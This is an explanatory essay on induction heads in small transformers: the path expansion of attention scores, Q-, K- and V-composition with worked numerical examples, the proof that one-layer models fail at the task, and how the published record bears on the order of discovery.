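Id  ⊗ A^h ⊗ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^h W_E)                  12 terms
A^g ⊗ A^h ⊗ (W_Eᵀ (W_OV^g)ᵀ W_QK W_OV^h W_E)       144 terms
```

The top term is the one-layer model's QK circuit, which directly compares the current token with the attended token. Every other term uses the output of at least one first-layer head.

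All the attention patterns in this list belong to the first layer, where scores depend only on tokens and positions, so the calculation is not circular. The list leaves out the position vectors. Counting them as a fourteenth part on each side would give 196 terms.

### Q-, K- and V-composition

We can now define the three kinds of composition by where they occur.

| Kind | What the later head builds from the earlier head's output | Where it appears | Effect |
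|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | Its queries | Attention scores, left slot | Changes what the present position looks for |
| K-composition | Its keys | Attention scores, middle slot | Changes which earlier positions match |
| V-composition | Its values | Logits, as a virtual attention head | Changes what the head moves |

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) gives an equivalent definition in terms of weights, in which a head composes with an earlier one when its W_Q, W_K or W_V reads from a subspace that the earlier head affects. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses the distinction between query, key and value composition to decide which pathways to disable in a two-layer model, to find out which ones are necessary for its task.

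Nanda illustrated all three kinds of composition on AXRP with the phrase "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Suppose earlier parts of the model have stored at "of" that a city should come next, and at "Tower" that this is a famous sight in a European capital and that it is in Paris. A later head can build its query from the information that a city should come next (Q-composition), find "Tower" by the information that it is a famous sight (K-composition), and move the information about Paris instead of the word "Tower" (V-composition).

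Although keys and values both come from the attended position, K- and V-composition are distinct because W_K and W_V are different low-rank matrices and can read different parts of the same vector. An induction head uses this, because its key has to describe the token before the attended position while its value describes the token at that position.

Two V-composed heads reduce to one virtual head, because moving information twice is still moving information. In Q- and K-composition, one head changes the other's attention pattern, so the two do not combine into a single head in this way.

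### The induction term

In the smallest induction circuit, a first-layer head attends to the previous token, and a second-layer head reads its output through K-composition. The relevant term is

Id ⊗ A^prev ⊗ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev W_E)

where "prev" marks the previous-token head and W_QK belongs to the second-layer head. Each factor has a definite job.

- Id in the left slot means that the query comes from the present token itself.
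- A^prev in the middle slot means that the key at position j comes from the token at position j − 1.
- W_E on the right embeds that previous token, and W_OV^prev writes a version of it into the residual stream at position j.
- W_Eᵀ on the left brings in the embedding of the present token, and W_QK compares it with what the previous-token head wrote.

Write M for the whole product in the brackets. If the previous-token head puts all its attention on the previous token, the term contributes

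score_ij = M(t_i, t_{j−1})

If M has large entries where its two tokens are the same and small entries elsewhere, the score is high exactly when the token before position j matches the current token. In the sentence about Ada Kowalczyk, the second "Ada" matches the "Ada" just before "Kowalczyk", so the head attends to "Kowalczyk" and its OV circuit copies that token.

M plays the same role for matching that a copying matrix plays for output, but it must distinguish about 50,000 tokens with a rank of only 64. It can do this because a match only has to score higher than the alternatives. If each token has its own direction, represented by a vector of length 1, the dot product of that vector with itself is 1, and its dot product with any other token's vector is less than 1. Nanda described an extreme case for copying, where two dimensions are enough in theory if the tokens are evenly spaced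 around a circle. When he trained a model to do this, it handled 100 points easily but had difficulty with 1,000. With more dimensions, the directions can be farther apart.

The expansion locates this mechanism precisely among the 169 terms. But all 12 K-composition terms have the same algebraic form, so learning that one of them involves a previous-token head and a matching matrix requires examining the trained weights.

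### A worked example

As an example, a model given the sequence A B C A has to predict what follows the last A. We assume that the previous-token head works perfectly, that M gives a score of β = 5 to identical tokens and 0 to different ones, and that all other score terms are 0. It is easier to compare the last A with each token first, then use A^prev to shift every result one place to the right.

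```
                          A   B   C   A
match with the last A     5   0   0   5
after A^prev              0   5   0   0
```

The upper row shows the result when a head compares tokens directly. The head attends to both copies of A, including the present one, and copying from them would predict another A. In the lower row, the match at position 1 has moved to position 2. The match at position 4 has disappeared because position 5 does not exist yet.

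Softmax turns the lower row into attention weights. Since e⁵ is about 148.4, position 2 receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or about 0.98.

| Position | Token | Previous token | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

Suppose the OV circuit adds 4 to a token's own logit when the head attends to it fully. The logit of B then rises by about 3.9, which makes B about 50 times more likely relative to any token whose logit stays the same. The logits of A and C rise by about 0.05 and 0.03.

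In the row for position 1, the previous-token head has no earlier token to attend to, and since its weights must add up to 1, it attends to the present token. The first A would then count as its own predecessor and also score 5, so the induction head would split its attention almost equally between A and B. The 2021 models avoid this with a special start token, which comes before the first A. The start token also adds a position with a score of 0, so the weight on B becomes e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 0.97.

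A score of 5 would be far too low in a long text. With one match among 2,048 positions, the matching position would get only about 7 percent of the attention, and β would have to be about 11.5 to restore it to 98 percent. When nothing matches, the direct token-to-token term can make the head attend to the start token by giving that token a score well above that of an ordinary mismatch but below that of a match.

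### Why an ordinary one-layer model cannot do this

With only one layer, every key comes from a token's own embedding and its position. The attention score from the second "Ada" to "Kowalczyk" is therefore the same whether "Kowalczyk" followed "Ada" or "Professor". Its position does not help, because it does not identify the preceding token. A head can attend to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the present token, but to find the token after that copy, it needs a key that combines information from two neighbouring positions.

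The one-layer model lacks the shift by one position that induction heads need, and adding a second layer is one way to provide it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes another, a change to the architecture called "smeared keys" that blends each token's key with the previous token's. With this change, a one-layer model can form induction heads too.

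The argument about scores does not rule out that a one-layer model with many heads could get the right answer by some other method. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, show that any such method requires a larger model as texts get longer. They imagine that Alice has a list of k bits, Bob has the position of one bit he wants to know, and only Alice may send a message. Since she does not know which bit Bob wants, her message must contain at least k bits in the worst case.

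They then turn this problem into a text. Alice's bits fill every second position, and Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and zeros before the others. The text ends with another question mark. If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the text is

`0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?`

The correct continuation is the token after the earlier question mark, which is 0, the bit Bob wants.

In a one-layer model, the scores of Alice's tokens do not depend on where Bob put his question mark. She can therefore add up the contributions of all her positions to each head and send Bob only the totals. Bob then adds his own part and calculates the model's answer. The message's length is proportional to hmp, where h is the number of heads, m the embedding dimension and p the number of bits of precision. The message cannot be much shorter than k bits, so hmp must grow at least in proportion to the length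 of the text. Alice cannot do this in a two-layer model, because the key for each of her bits can include the token that Bob put before it.

The proof allows any form of positional encoding, so it closes the loophole for texts of unlimited length. It does not rule out a one-layer solution for a model of the size used in 2021, because the texts have at most 2,048 tokens, while 12 heads, 768 dimensions and, say, 16 bits of precision give a product, hmp, of about 147,000. For such models, the stronger evidence is that training does not find a one-layer solution. Sanford and colleagues report that in 2023 Bietti and colleagues had difficulty training one-layer transformers on a version of the task, while two-layer transformers could learn it.

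*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no feed-forward layers can implement a basic induction head. In that construction, the first head's query and key weights are zero, so only position determines where it attends, and the second head compares tokens without using position. The two heads have the same roles in the induction term.

### Pointer arithmetic

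Some transformers add position vectors to the residual stream itself, which allows a different induction mechanism. Elhage and colleagues call it pointer arithmetic, because the model moves and adjusts a position as a program might handle a memory address. It works as follows on the sequence A B C A.

1. At the last A, a first-layer head looks for an earlier copy of the same token and finds it at position 1.
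2. The head copies the position vector from there, so the residual stream at position 4 now records "position 1".
3. The second-layer head builds its query from this record and rotates it forward by one position, so that it matches the key at position 2.
4. The head attends to B and copies it.

The first-layer head is usually called a duplicate-token head. It must avoid attending to the current token, which always matches itself perfectly. In the exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the solution uses four dimensions of the queries and keys to compare content and another four to lower the current position's score.

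Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, set the two mechanisms side by side. With K-composition, the previous-token head matches positions and the induction head matches tokens. With pointer arithmetic, the duplicate-token head matches tokens and the induction head matches positions. Because the first head's output goes into the query, this is Q-composition, and its term is

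A^dup ⊗ Id ⊗ (W_Pᵀ (W_OV^dup)ᵀ W_QK W_P)

where "dup" marks the duplicate-token head and W_P is the matrix of position vectors, which acts on positions instead of tokens.

The models in the 2021 paper cannot use this route directly, because their residual stream carries no position vectors to copy. The same is true of models with rotary attention, a popular method that encodes position by rotating queries and keys. When a model could use either mechanism, the second head's attention pattern looks the same with both. Telling them apart requires looking at the first-layer head or finding out whether its output enters the second head's query or key.

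### Repeated tokens and longer matches

With the minimal induction term, a head attends equally to every token that has followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In A B A C A, both B and C follow an earlier A, so with β = 5 each gets about 0.495 of the attention and the head promotes them equally. Sanford and colleagues define the task so that the right answer is the token after the most recent earlier A, which is C. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, notes that the induction task has several variants and that each needs a slightly different solution. A head could favour the most recent match if its scores also included a term for position.

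An induction head can also use more of the context. Elhage and colleagues mention that some two-layer models develop a first-layer head that attends a little further back than the previous token. They presume it does so to create a term of the form A^−1 ⊗ A^−2 ⊗ W, where A^−1 attends one token back and A^−2 attends two tokens back. This term compares the token before the present one with the token two places before the attended one, and is one of the 144 terms that combine Q- and K-composition.

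In the sequence X A B Y A C X A, the last A matches the tokens before B and C equally well, but the X before it matches only the X before "A B". If the longer match adds 3 to the score, B scores 8 and C still scores 5. B then gets about 95 percent of the attention and C about 5 percent. This matters in ordinary text, where a common word such as "in" may have many earlier copies but a repeated phrase usually has only one likely continuation.

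Theorists call a head that matches the last k tokens an induction head of order k. Earlier work showed that three layers with one head each can handle any k, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough.

In deeper models, induction heads don't have to match tokens. A more recent study by Anthropic on the Transformer Circuits Thread found induction heads in all layers of a model. Those in early layers often copied literally, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely, in ways that a score based on identical tokens does not measure. Queries and keys in the middle layers can draw on the output of many earlier heads and MLPs.

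## Three views of what the notation contributed

The induction mechanism corresponds to exactly one of the 169 terms in the expanded attention scores, but this doesn't establish whether anyone used the expansion to find it. There are three main views. The first is that rewriting the transformer guided the discovery of induction heads. The second is that researchers first saw the heads in plots of attention, then used the rewriting to organise what they had seen. The third is that the algebra mattered but the ⊗ symbol did not.

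### The rewriting guided the discovery

Elhage and colleagues come close to this view in their introduction. They write that thinking about transformers in a "new but mathematically equivalent way" let them make sense of the small models, and in the next sentence they present induction heads as their most notable finding. Later, they write a single head as A ⊗ W_OV and say that this form "surfaces a lot of structure which may have previously been harder to observe".

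An equivalent formula can contribute to a discovery by suggesting a next step. Elhage and colleagues call tensors "a much more natural language" for what a head does. Once a head is written as a single operator, one can multiply out the layers and then the attention scores. Every term in which a second-layer head reads from a first-layer head contains a product of their weight matrices, and one can calculate the size of that product without running the model. The algebra therefore gives researchers a list of interactions between heads to examine and a way to rank them.

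The published analysis of the two-layer model follows this route. Elhage and colleagues first measure how strongly each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head. One first-layer head stands out because some of the second-layer heads use its output to form their keys. They describe the model as having a "fairly narrowly scoped" mystery, and only then turn to the attention patterns. When they later consider whether their evidence is circular, they write that they originally looked at these heads because the heads' K-composition was above chance. Taken literally, this means they singled out the induction heads from the weights before anyone knew what those heads did.

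However, a paper's argument is often tidier than the research behind it, and "originally" may refer only to the analysis of this one model. Of the more general remarks, the one about surfacing structure concerns a single head, which has no composition. The one about a new way of thinking covers everything in the paper, including the residual stream and the paths, so it isn't specifically about the ⊗ symbol.

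The contribution of the rewriting is also hard to separate from that of using such small models. Quanta Magazine (2022) credited the simplification, reporting that removing the neuron layers and all but one or two attention layers let the researchers spot a link to simpler models they already understood. Elhage and colleagues use the path expansion to demonstrate this link, which is between one-layer transformers and bigram models. Both the small models and the algebra could have been necessary.

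*Graphical tensor notation for interpretability* makes a better argument for notation itself. It draws tensors as shapes and the sums between them as connecting lines. The paper argues that ordinary notation makes it easy to "lose sight of the overall structure", and that diagrams make equivalences easier to see. Its second half applies the diagrams to the 2021 paper. If equivalent notations can differ this much in what they make obvious, the choice of ⊗ could have affected what Anthropic's researchers noticed, though the same argument implies that ⊗ may not have been the best choice.

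### Observation came first and the notation organised it

The case for this view has no named advocate. It combines scattered remarks by people who were explaining something else.

Elhage and colleagues include an interactive plot of the two-layer model's attention on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. They suggest that readers look for off-diagonal lines and examine the tokens that make up "Dursley" and "Potters". Before explaining how induction heads work, they tell readers who have explored the plot that they "may have already guessed what induction heads do".

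On AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Nanda why the group found induction first. Nanda gave two likely reasons. Induction is very useful to a model, because a model that recognises a 30-token repeat after five tokens can easily predict the other 25. It is also easy to see. If tokens 0 to 30 occur again as tokens 100 to 130, an induction head attends 99 positions back from every repeated token, which appears as a diagonal stripe on a heat map of its attention.

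The team also had good visualisation tools. According to the contribution statement in the 2021 paper, Nelson Elhage and Catherine Olsson built an internal website where colleagues could edit a text and see the model's activations and attention patterns change. Olsson had also carefully characterised dozens of neurons and attention heads. The paper does not present the website, but Elhage and colleagues call it "very important to the evolution of our thinking". They write that without visualisations, researchers have to rely on summary statistics, which are very limiting for something as complicated as a neural network.

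These remarks suggest a plausible history. Someone looking through heads on the website notices a stripe, tries other texts, and realizes that the head continues repeated sequences. They still don't know how the head finds the right position, and they work that out by expanding the attention scores.

None of the remarks establishes that this happened. Nanda joined Anthropic after the discovery and told Filan that he "can't really speak to the historiography", so he was explaining why induction heads are easy to find, not reporting how anyone found them. The comment about the website concerns the team's thinking in general. The *Harry Potter* plot is weaker evidence than it seems because Elhage and colleagues had coloured the heads that take part in K-composition, so readers guessing what the induction heads do already have a hint, derived from the algebra, about which heads to look at.

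### The algebra mattered but the symbol did not

Neel Nanda advised newcomers in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* (October 2022) to skim or skip the tensor products and eigenvalues, which he said had the "worst effort per unit insight" of anything in the 2021 paper. He kept that wording in version 2 of the list (2024). In both versions, he told readers to engage deeply with the residual stream, the QK and OV matrices, the idea of interpreting paths, and why induction heads need K-composition.

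In 2023, Nanda told AXRP that readers could "totally skip all of the tensor product notation". When Filan said he had liked it, Nanda said he had too, and that it was fun for people with a background in mathematics. But he said people he had mentored spent many hours on the tensor products, the eigenvalues, and the virtual weights, which are products of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights. They seemed to put more effort into these than into the rest of the paper, and he thought all three were "just not essential".

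Filan's reaction shows that the value of a notation depends on who is using it. Advice that saves a beginner many hours doesn't show whether the symbol helped the people who chose it.

Nanda does not defend all of the algebra either. He called the full list of paths a "godawful combinatorial explosion". For him, the use of a path between two things we can interpret is that it lets us ignore what we can't interpret in between. His example is the model with no layers. We know what its tokens and logits mean, but the numbers in the narrow vector between them have no fixed meaning. For any invertible matrix R,

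(W_U R⁻¹)(R W_E) = W_U W_E

so we could replace the embedding with R W_E and the unembedding with W_U R⁻¹. Every number in the middle could change while every prediction stayed the same. Nanda therefore multiplies the matrices together and interprets the result. The same applies to a head that attends to the previous token and predicts that it will occur again, where he would interpret the whole route from that token through the head's OV matrix to the output.

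Elhage and colleagues give a related reason for working with paths. In an ordinary transformer, each MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the 25 layers before that point together have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the 25 layers after it. Elhage and colleagues expect a vector that carries so much information to be unusually hard to interpret, so they prefer to trace the separate connections that run through it.

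Filan objected that someone who studies only the multiplied-out table may forget that it came through a narrow bottleneck and so has low rank. Nanda replied that he didn't really know how much this mattered, but he guessed that it mattered little, because the bottleneck loses mostly noise, which the softmax helps to clean up. He conceded that this reasoning would be dangerous with a system trying to defeat the researchers' tools, since the system might hide something in the details they dismissed as noise.

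Nanda also explained the induction head to Filan without any formula, so someone who already knows about K-composition can describe it in words. That doesn't establish whether words would have been enough to discover it, and Nanda's advice is about how to learn from the paper. He says in *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that he does not necessarily expect his co-authors to agree with his comments.

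Later readers also tend to remember the algebra more than the tensor-product symbol. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of reading notes, ranks the paper's "mathematical language" above its attempt to reverse-engineer small models. The notes list residual streams, QK and OV circuits, and path expansions as the framework that later research built on, but not tensor products.

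### Where the views part

The three views are mostly compatible. Anthropic's researchers may have noticed the stripes first and then used the algebra to explain them, and they may not have needed ⊗. The views disagree on four points.

1. **What came first.** If the rewriting guided the discovery, the researchers must have had at least part of it before they recognised induction heads. If observation came first, they recognised the heads and then worked out the theory. Nanda's view of the symbol is compatible with either order. The order alone would not settle the matter, because researchers can have a formula for months without using it to find anything.

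2. **What observation can show unaided.** An attention plot shows where a head attends, but the disagreement is over how much one can infer from that. Elhage and colleagues say that the pattern of an induction head is very informative, yet someone who knew nothing about K-composition would "totally misunderstand" the previous-token head. They suspect that methods based on gradients, which measure how much a small change in an input affects the output, could miss the connection too. If a head gives a token a weight p, the rate at which p changes with that token's score is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.02 when p is 0.98, so the more confidently an induction head attends, the less its key seems to matter.

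3. **What only the expansion supplied.** The best candidate is the K-composition term, which specifies how the two heads work together and which matrix to examine. But one could also switch off the previous-token head in a running model and see whether the induction head stops working. If that is enough to reveal the connection, the expansion supplied an explanation and not the discovery itself. The explanation may also be incomplete. In the 2024 version of his list, Nanda adds a caveat that the paper somewhat overstates how fully we can understand tiny attention-only models mathematically.

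4. **Whether another notation would have served.** Elhage and colleagues offer several equivalent ways to read ⊗ and invite readers to choose whichever they find most comfortable. They also suggest that a description of attention by Shazeer and colleagues, written as "einsums" (sums over labelled indices), may express the same structure. Course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, remark that notation in the field is not very standardised, and use the notation of a different introductory paper to describe the 2021 framework. All these alternatives can express the result, but it is harder to know whether they would have made it as easy to find.

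## What the published record says about the order of discovery

Both Anthropic papers end with a statement of who did what, and both statements mention Chris Olah, who led the 2021 project. Elhage and colleagues write that he developed the foundational ideas of the framework, discovered induction heads, and guided theoretical progress. The list is not chronological, since he must have guided the theory throughout.

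"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes its framework as the result of "ongoing conversations and empirical investigation" by Chris Olah, Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson and Neel Nanda over the previous year. It says that the contributions cannot all be disentangled, but in two of its examples, experiments shaped the theory. Elhage found signs that some neurons delete information from the residual stream, which influenced the idea of the stream as a channel between layers. Olsson's close study of individual neurons and heads influenced how the group thought about the parts of a model. Experiments on large models also informed the framework, although the paper analyzes only tiny ones. The researchers therefore developed the framework while they were studying models. However, none of the examples explains how Olah came across induction heads.

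The 2022 statement also covers the induction bump, a short bump in the training-loss curve when induction heads form. According to Olsson and colleagues, Olah first discovered it in a two-layer model. The loss curve averages the model's errors on individual tokens, and Olah had the idea of checking which tokens' errors changed most across the bump. He also made the connection to in-context learning. Olsson did most of the research that followed, with Olah as her mentor.

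Neither statement includes dates or the order in which Olah noticed the heads and the bump. He may have seen the bump first and looked for a change inside the model to explain it, or he may have already known about the heads and recognized the bump as the moment they form. The name "induction bump" doesn't show which came first, because he could have chosen it long after he first saw the bump.

It is also unclear what counts as discovering induction heads. Olsson and colleagues admit that the first paper was vague about the definition, and that the group had "found a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together". The cluster includes both where these heads attend and how they depend on a previous-token head. Someone could have seen the attention pattern in a plot weeks before anyone understood the dependence, so the algebra might have come after the pattern was discovered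 but before the mechanism was.

Olsson and colleagues' summary of the first paper connects the mathematical decomposition with explaining how induction heads work, and lists separately the finding that these heads occur in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. This fits a history in which the group had already noticed the heads and then used the algebra to explain them. But Olsson and colleagues' introduction, like the first paper's, mentions the framework first and induction heads afterwards as a finding, which fits equally well with the algebra having led to the discovery.

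### The tools they used

The team's internal website made induction heads easy to spot by eye. It ran on Garcon, a library that Elhage wrote with help from Olah and others to give access to the activations and parameters of models of any size. Olah, who discovered induction heads, built tools for looking at attention, including PySvelte, a library for using interactive visualizations from Python. He also created many of the group's visualizations.

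But the group also had tools for the algebra. Garcon gives access to weights as well as activations, and the researchers wrote another library that multiplies chains of weight matrices efficiently, which they used to measure composition between heads. Elhage and colleagues do not say when any of these tools became available. If the website had been running before the discovery and the matrix library had not, the case that observation led to the discovery would be much stronger.

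The evidence is better for how Olah found some later examples. Olsson and colleagues credit him with discovering the heads they use to show that induction heads in large models can do more than literal copying, such as helping to translate. They also say that analyzing weights is much more complicated in large models with MLP layers, which is why they define induction heads by their behaviour. Olah therefore probably found these examples by looking at what the heads did on particular texts, though by then he already knew what an induction head looked like.

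### The remark about K-composition

The best written evidence that the algebra came first is a remark by Elhage and colleagues that they "originally looked at these attention heads" because of their high K-composition. Olah drafted the paper, so the remark may well come from the discoverer.

The context suggests a narrower meaning for "originally". The authors have just plotted each head's eigenvalue scores for copying and matching, and all the induction heads fall in one corner. They then ask whether this result is circular, because they selected the heads by their K-composition and calculated the matching score from the K-composition term. To answer that, they need to explain how they selected the heads in this model, not how someone first found such heads, perhaps in a different model. They also write that they have now "come back" to the K-composition term, so "originally" most naturally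 refers to an earlier step of the same analysis.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" contrasts its approach with earlier studies of attention and explains that it studies toy models only "to illustrate and support our theory". This suggests that the researchers already had at least part of the theory when they did the published analysis, which may also be why that analysis begins with composition.

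Nanda declines to give a history, but he says that he joined Anthropic after the discovery, and he told AXRP that he could claim some credit for naming Q-, K- and V-composition. If he is right on both points, the names came after the discovery. Elhage and colleagues also credit him with greatly improving their thinking about how heads compose, and with carrying out the analysis of toy models with Olah. At least some of the theory of composition, and some of the analysis that contains the remark, must therefore have come after the discovery too.

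Olah could still have found the heads through the algebra. He may have multiplied two heads' weight matrices and noticed an unusually large result before anyone called it K-composition. The toy-model analysis relied heavily on earlier experiments, many of them by Elhage and Olsson, and one of those could have included such a calculation. The group's software might have made the heads easier to find this way, because a bug that the authors later corrected made their composition score respond very strongly to induction heads. This is all conjecture, though, and the remark is weak evidence for it.

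### Olah's talk before publication

Before either paper came out, Olah described the research in a Stanford CS25 guest lecture, *Transformer Circuits, Induction Heads, In-Context Learning*. He called it his first public talk on the subject, said he expected to publish in a month or two, or maybe longer, and warned that the ideas were still a little confused in his mind. The talk is therefore closer to the events than the papers, and less polished.

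He begins with what he calls a mystery, which is that within a few hundred training steps, models suddenly become much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens. He describes this as a strange behaviour that the group had discovered and wanted to understand. It happens in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones, so he suggests that understanding both might give a big clue to the cause.

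He then follows these steps:

1. He rewrites the transformer as a sum of paths and reads skip-trigrams from the weights of a one-layer model.
2. He expands a two-layer model and reports tests showing that the second-layer heads contribute far more than the first-layer heads.
3. He uses the eigenvalues of the OV circuits to identify copying heads, and finds that seven out of 12 are copying.
4. He plots the attention of one of these copying heads on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* and points out the induction pattern.
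5. He introduces the name "induction head", and then explains the part played by an earlier head.
6. He proposes that the sudden improvement happens because these heads form, and tests the idea by removing heads.

Before the fourth step, Olah says that one could continue with the expanded equation for the attention scores or look "empirically" at what the attention patterns do. He chooses to look at the patterns. If he is retracing the research, the jump in in-context learning would have raised the question, and the researchers would then have used the algebra to narrow the search, seen the behaviour in a plot, and explained it through K-composition.

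This would be a compromise between the view that the rewriting guided the discovery and the view that observation came first. The second and third steps depend on the algebra, because the copying scores are computed from the multiplied-out OV circuits. But those scores do not distinguish an induction head from a head that copies skip-trigrams. In the talk, the attention plot shows the difference.

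The talk may not be a reliable history, however. Olah says he starts with the mystery to motivate the rest. His order also differs from that of the 2022 contribution statement, which begins with the bump in a two-layer model, then covers per-token losses, and ends with the link to in-context learning. In the talk, the jump in in-context learning comes first, and the bump appears later as a small trace of it in the loss curve. So he seems to have rearranged at least this part for his audience.

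The group also cannot have trained its first two-layer model because of the mystery, since Olah first saw the bump in a model of that kind. The mystery could still have been a reason to study such models more closely.

The talk contains one direct comment about method. After summarizing the one-layer results, Olah describes the approach as very bottom-up because the group tried to understand the model's structure without starting from assumptions about what it was doing. This supports the idea that the rewriting guided the research, but he was talking about the one-layer model, which has no induction heads.

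### Publication dates and order of explanation

Elhage and colleagues published their paper on December 22, 2021, and Olsson and colleagues published theirs on March 8, 2022. Olah gave a talk before either date that already included main results from both papers. He showed the path expansion, the jump in in-context learning, and a head that helps with translation between French and English. The publication dates therefore don't establish that the group worked out the algebra first, then found induction heads in the small models, and later noticed the bump.

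"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" mentions that large models form many induction heads and announces a forthcoming paper, which became "In-context Learning and Induction Heads." The videos Anthropic released with the first paper also covered the bump in the training loss. So the publication dates give the order in which the researchers finished writing up their results, which may differ from the order in which they found them.

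Nor can we take the order of discovery from the order of explanation, because the group used several.

| Account | Starting point | How it picks out the induction heads | Where the bump comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford CS25 | A sudden improvement in in-context learning | Copying scores, then an attention plot | Near the start, with an explanation at the end |
| Elhage and colleagues | A new way of writing transformers | K-composition, then an attention plot | Only in the follow-up paper |
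| Olsson and colleagues | Induction heads as an earlier result | Behaviour on repeated random tokens | Throughout the argument |

Olah both gave the talk and drafted the first paper, so the differences between them are especially informative. He introduces induction heads through copying in the talk and through K-composition in the paper. At most one of these can be how he found them, and possibly neither is. The talk also presents the importance tests as a reason to concentrate on the second-layer heads, but in the paper they come after the authors have identified and explained the induction heads.

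Scientific papers normally present ideas in the order that is easiest to follow, which may not be the order in which the researchers found them. A transformer's equations are a sensible starting point for "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", even if the research began when someone noticed a strange stripe in a plot.

Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI*, from April 2022, presents another order, with the problem before the solution. It first describes the problem of how a model could continue "Doctor Gigamuru went to the store because Doctor …" when it has never seen the invented name, then says that "a solution emerged" when the researchers studied a two-layer model. This order explains clearly what the second layer adds, but nothing in the article indicates that the group was looking for a solution to this problem. Olah, Elhage and Olsson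 all spoke to the magazine, but their quoted remarks concern what the heads do, not how anyone first noticed them.

Olsson and Elhage also discussed both papers on The Gradient's podcast in August 2022 (*Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage*, 2022). The episode's published outline moves from transformer circuits to a toy transformer, induction heads and in-context learning. Like the papers, the outline shows the order in which the subject is explained but doesn't date the research.

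Even the people involved might find it hard to put the steps in order. Olah told his Stanford audience that he had worked on vision models for eight years before that year, so his work on the framework, the heads and the bump probably took place within about a year. The group was running experiments and developing the theory at the same time, so a plot could prompt a calculation, and the result could lead someone to re-examine the plots the same afternoon.

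## What attention patterns and the loss curve show without the algebra

It is unclear from the published record whether the plots or the algebra came first. But we can still ask how much a researcher could have learned about induction heads by plotting attention, watching the loss during training and switching off parts of the model, without expanding a product of layers.

### The diagonal stripe

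When a passage repeats 100 tokens later, an induction head attends 99 tokens back at every step, producing the diagonal stripe Nanda described. A shorter example, with four tokens that occur twice, shows this stripe on a heat map.

```
              A  B  C  D  A  B  C  D
second A      .  #  .  .  .  .  .  .
second B      .  .  #  .  .  .  .  .
second C      .  .  .  #  .  .  .  .
second D      .  .  .  .  #  .  .  .
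```

Each row is an attending token, and each column is a token it can attend to. The copies are four tokens apart, and the stripe shows attention to the token three positions back.

Other heads produce stripes too, but in different places. A previous-token head has one right beside the main diagonal, whether or not the text repeats. A head that attends to earlier copies of the current token would have one four tokens back in this example. Inserting a few tokens between the two copies helps tell an induction head from a previous-token head. The induction head's stripe moves by the number of tokens inserted, while the previous-token head's stripe stays where it is.

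Nanda told AXRP that the stripe is clean, sharp and "very distinctive" to someone looking through heads on a lot of text. This is a good argument that the heads could be found by eye in a two-layer model, which has only 24 patterns to look through. It assumes that some of the text contains a long repeat, such as a forum thread in which people quote each other. Most paragraphs of a novel don't contain one.

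### Value-weighted patterns and *Harry Potter*

In ordinary text, the stripe appears as short pieces wherever a name or phrase repeats. These pieces can be hard to see because an induction head puts much of its attention on the start token when the current token has no earlier match.

Elhage and colleagues plotted value-weighted attention, which multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the attended position. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the start token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 on a name whose value vector has length 2. The start token dominates the ordinary plot, but the weighted plot shows 0.09 for the start token and 0.2 for the name, which is closer to what the head moves from each position. The calculation uses only numbers that the model already computes when it runs.

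The opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* suits this kind of plot because it repeats unusual names. "The Dursleys" takes up four tokens, the last of which is "leys". When the name recurs, the head can attend from the middle of the word to the "leys" of an earlier copy. Elhage and colleagues warn that one text, especially a well-known one, is weak evidence of how a head behaves in general. A model may have memorized the passage, and even if it hasn't, "leys" is a likely continuation for other reasons.

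### Repeated random tokens

The test on random tokens repeated three times rules this out, because the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token earlier in the sequence. Olsson and colleagues point out that using random tokens also rules out the simpler explanation that a copying head attends to any earlier token that could plausibly come next.

In the 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues call this test "pretty strong evidence" for their account of what induction heads do, before they explain how the heads work. The test uses no algebra, and a researcher who had noticed a stripe could have thought of it immediately.

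### Defining induction heads by what they do

By 2022 the group had made the test into a definition. For Olsson and colleagues, an induction head is any head that does two things on repeated random tokens:

- **Prefix matching:** it attends to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token, or of the last few tokens.
- **Copying:** its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

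"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines induction heads narrowly by their behaviour, because weights are so hard to analyze in large models. It then examines separately whether these heads do anything more general and whether, in small models, they match the known mechanism.

The prefix-matching score is the average attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. It is averaged over ten texts, each made of a start token and then a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times, leaving out the most common and least common tokens. The copying score is calculated by passing the head's output through the unembedding and measuring how much of the total increase in logits went to the attended token. It ranges from −1 to 1. The copying test omitted the start token by mistake, and according to the paper, some heads may have got misleadingly low scores as a result.

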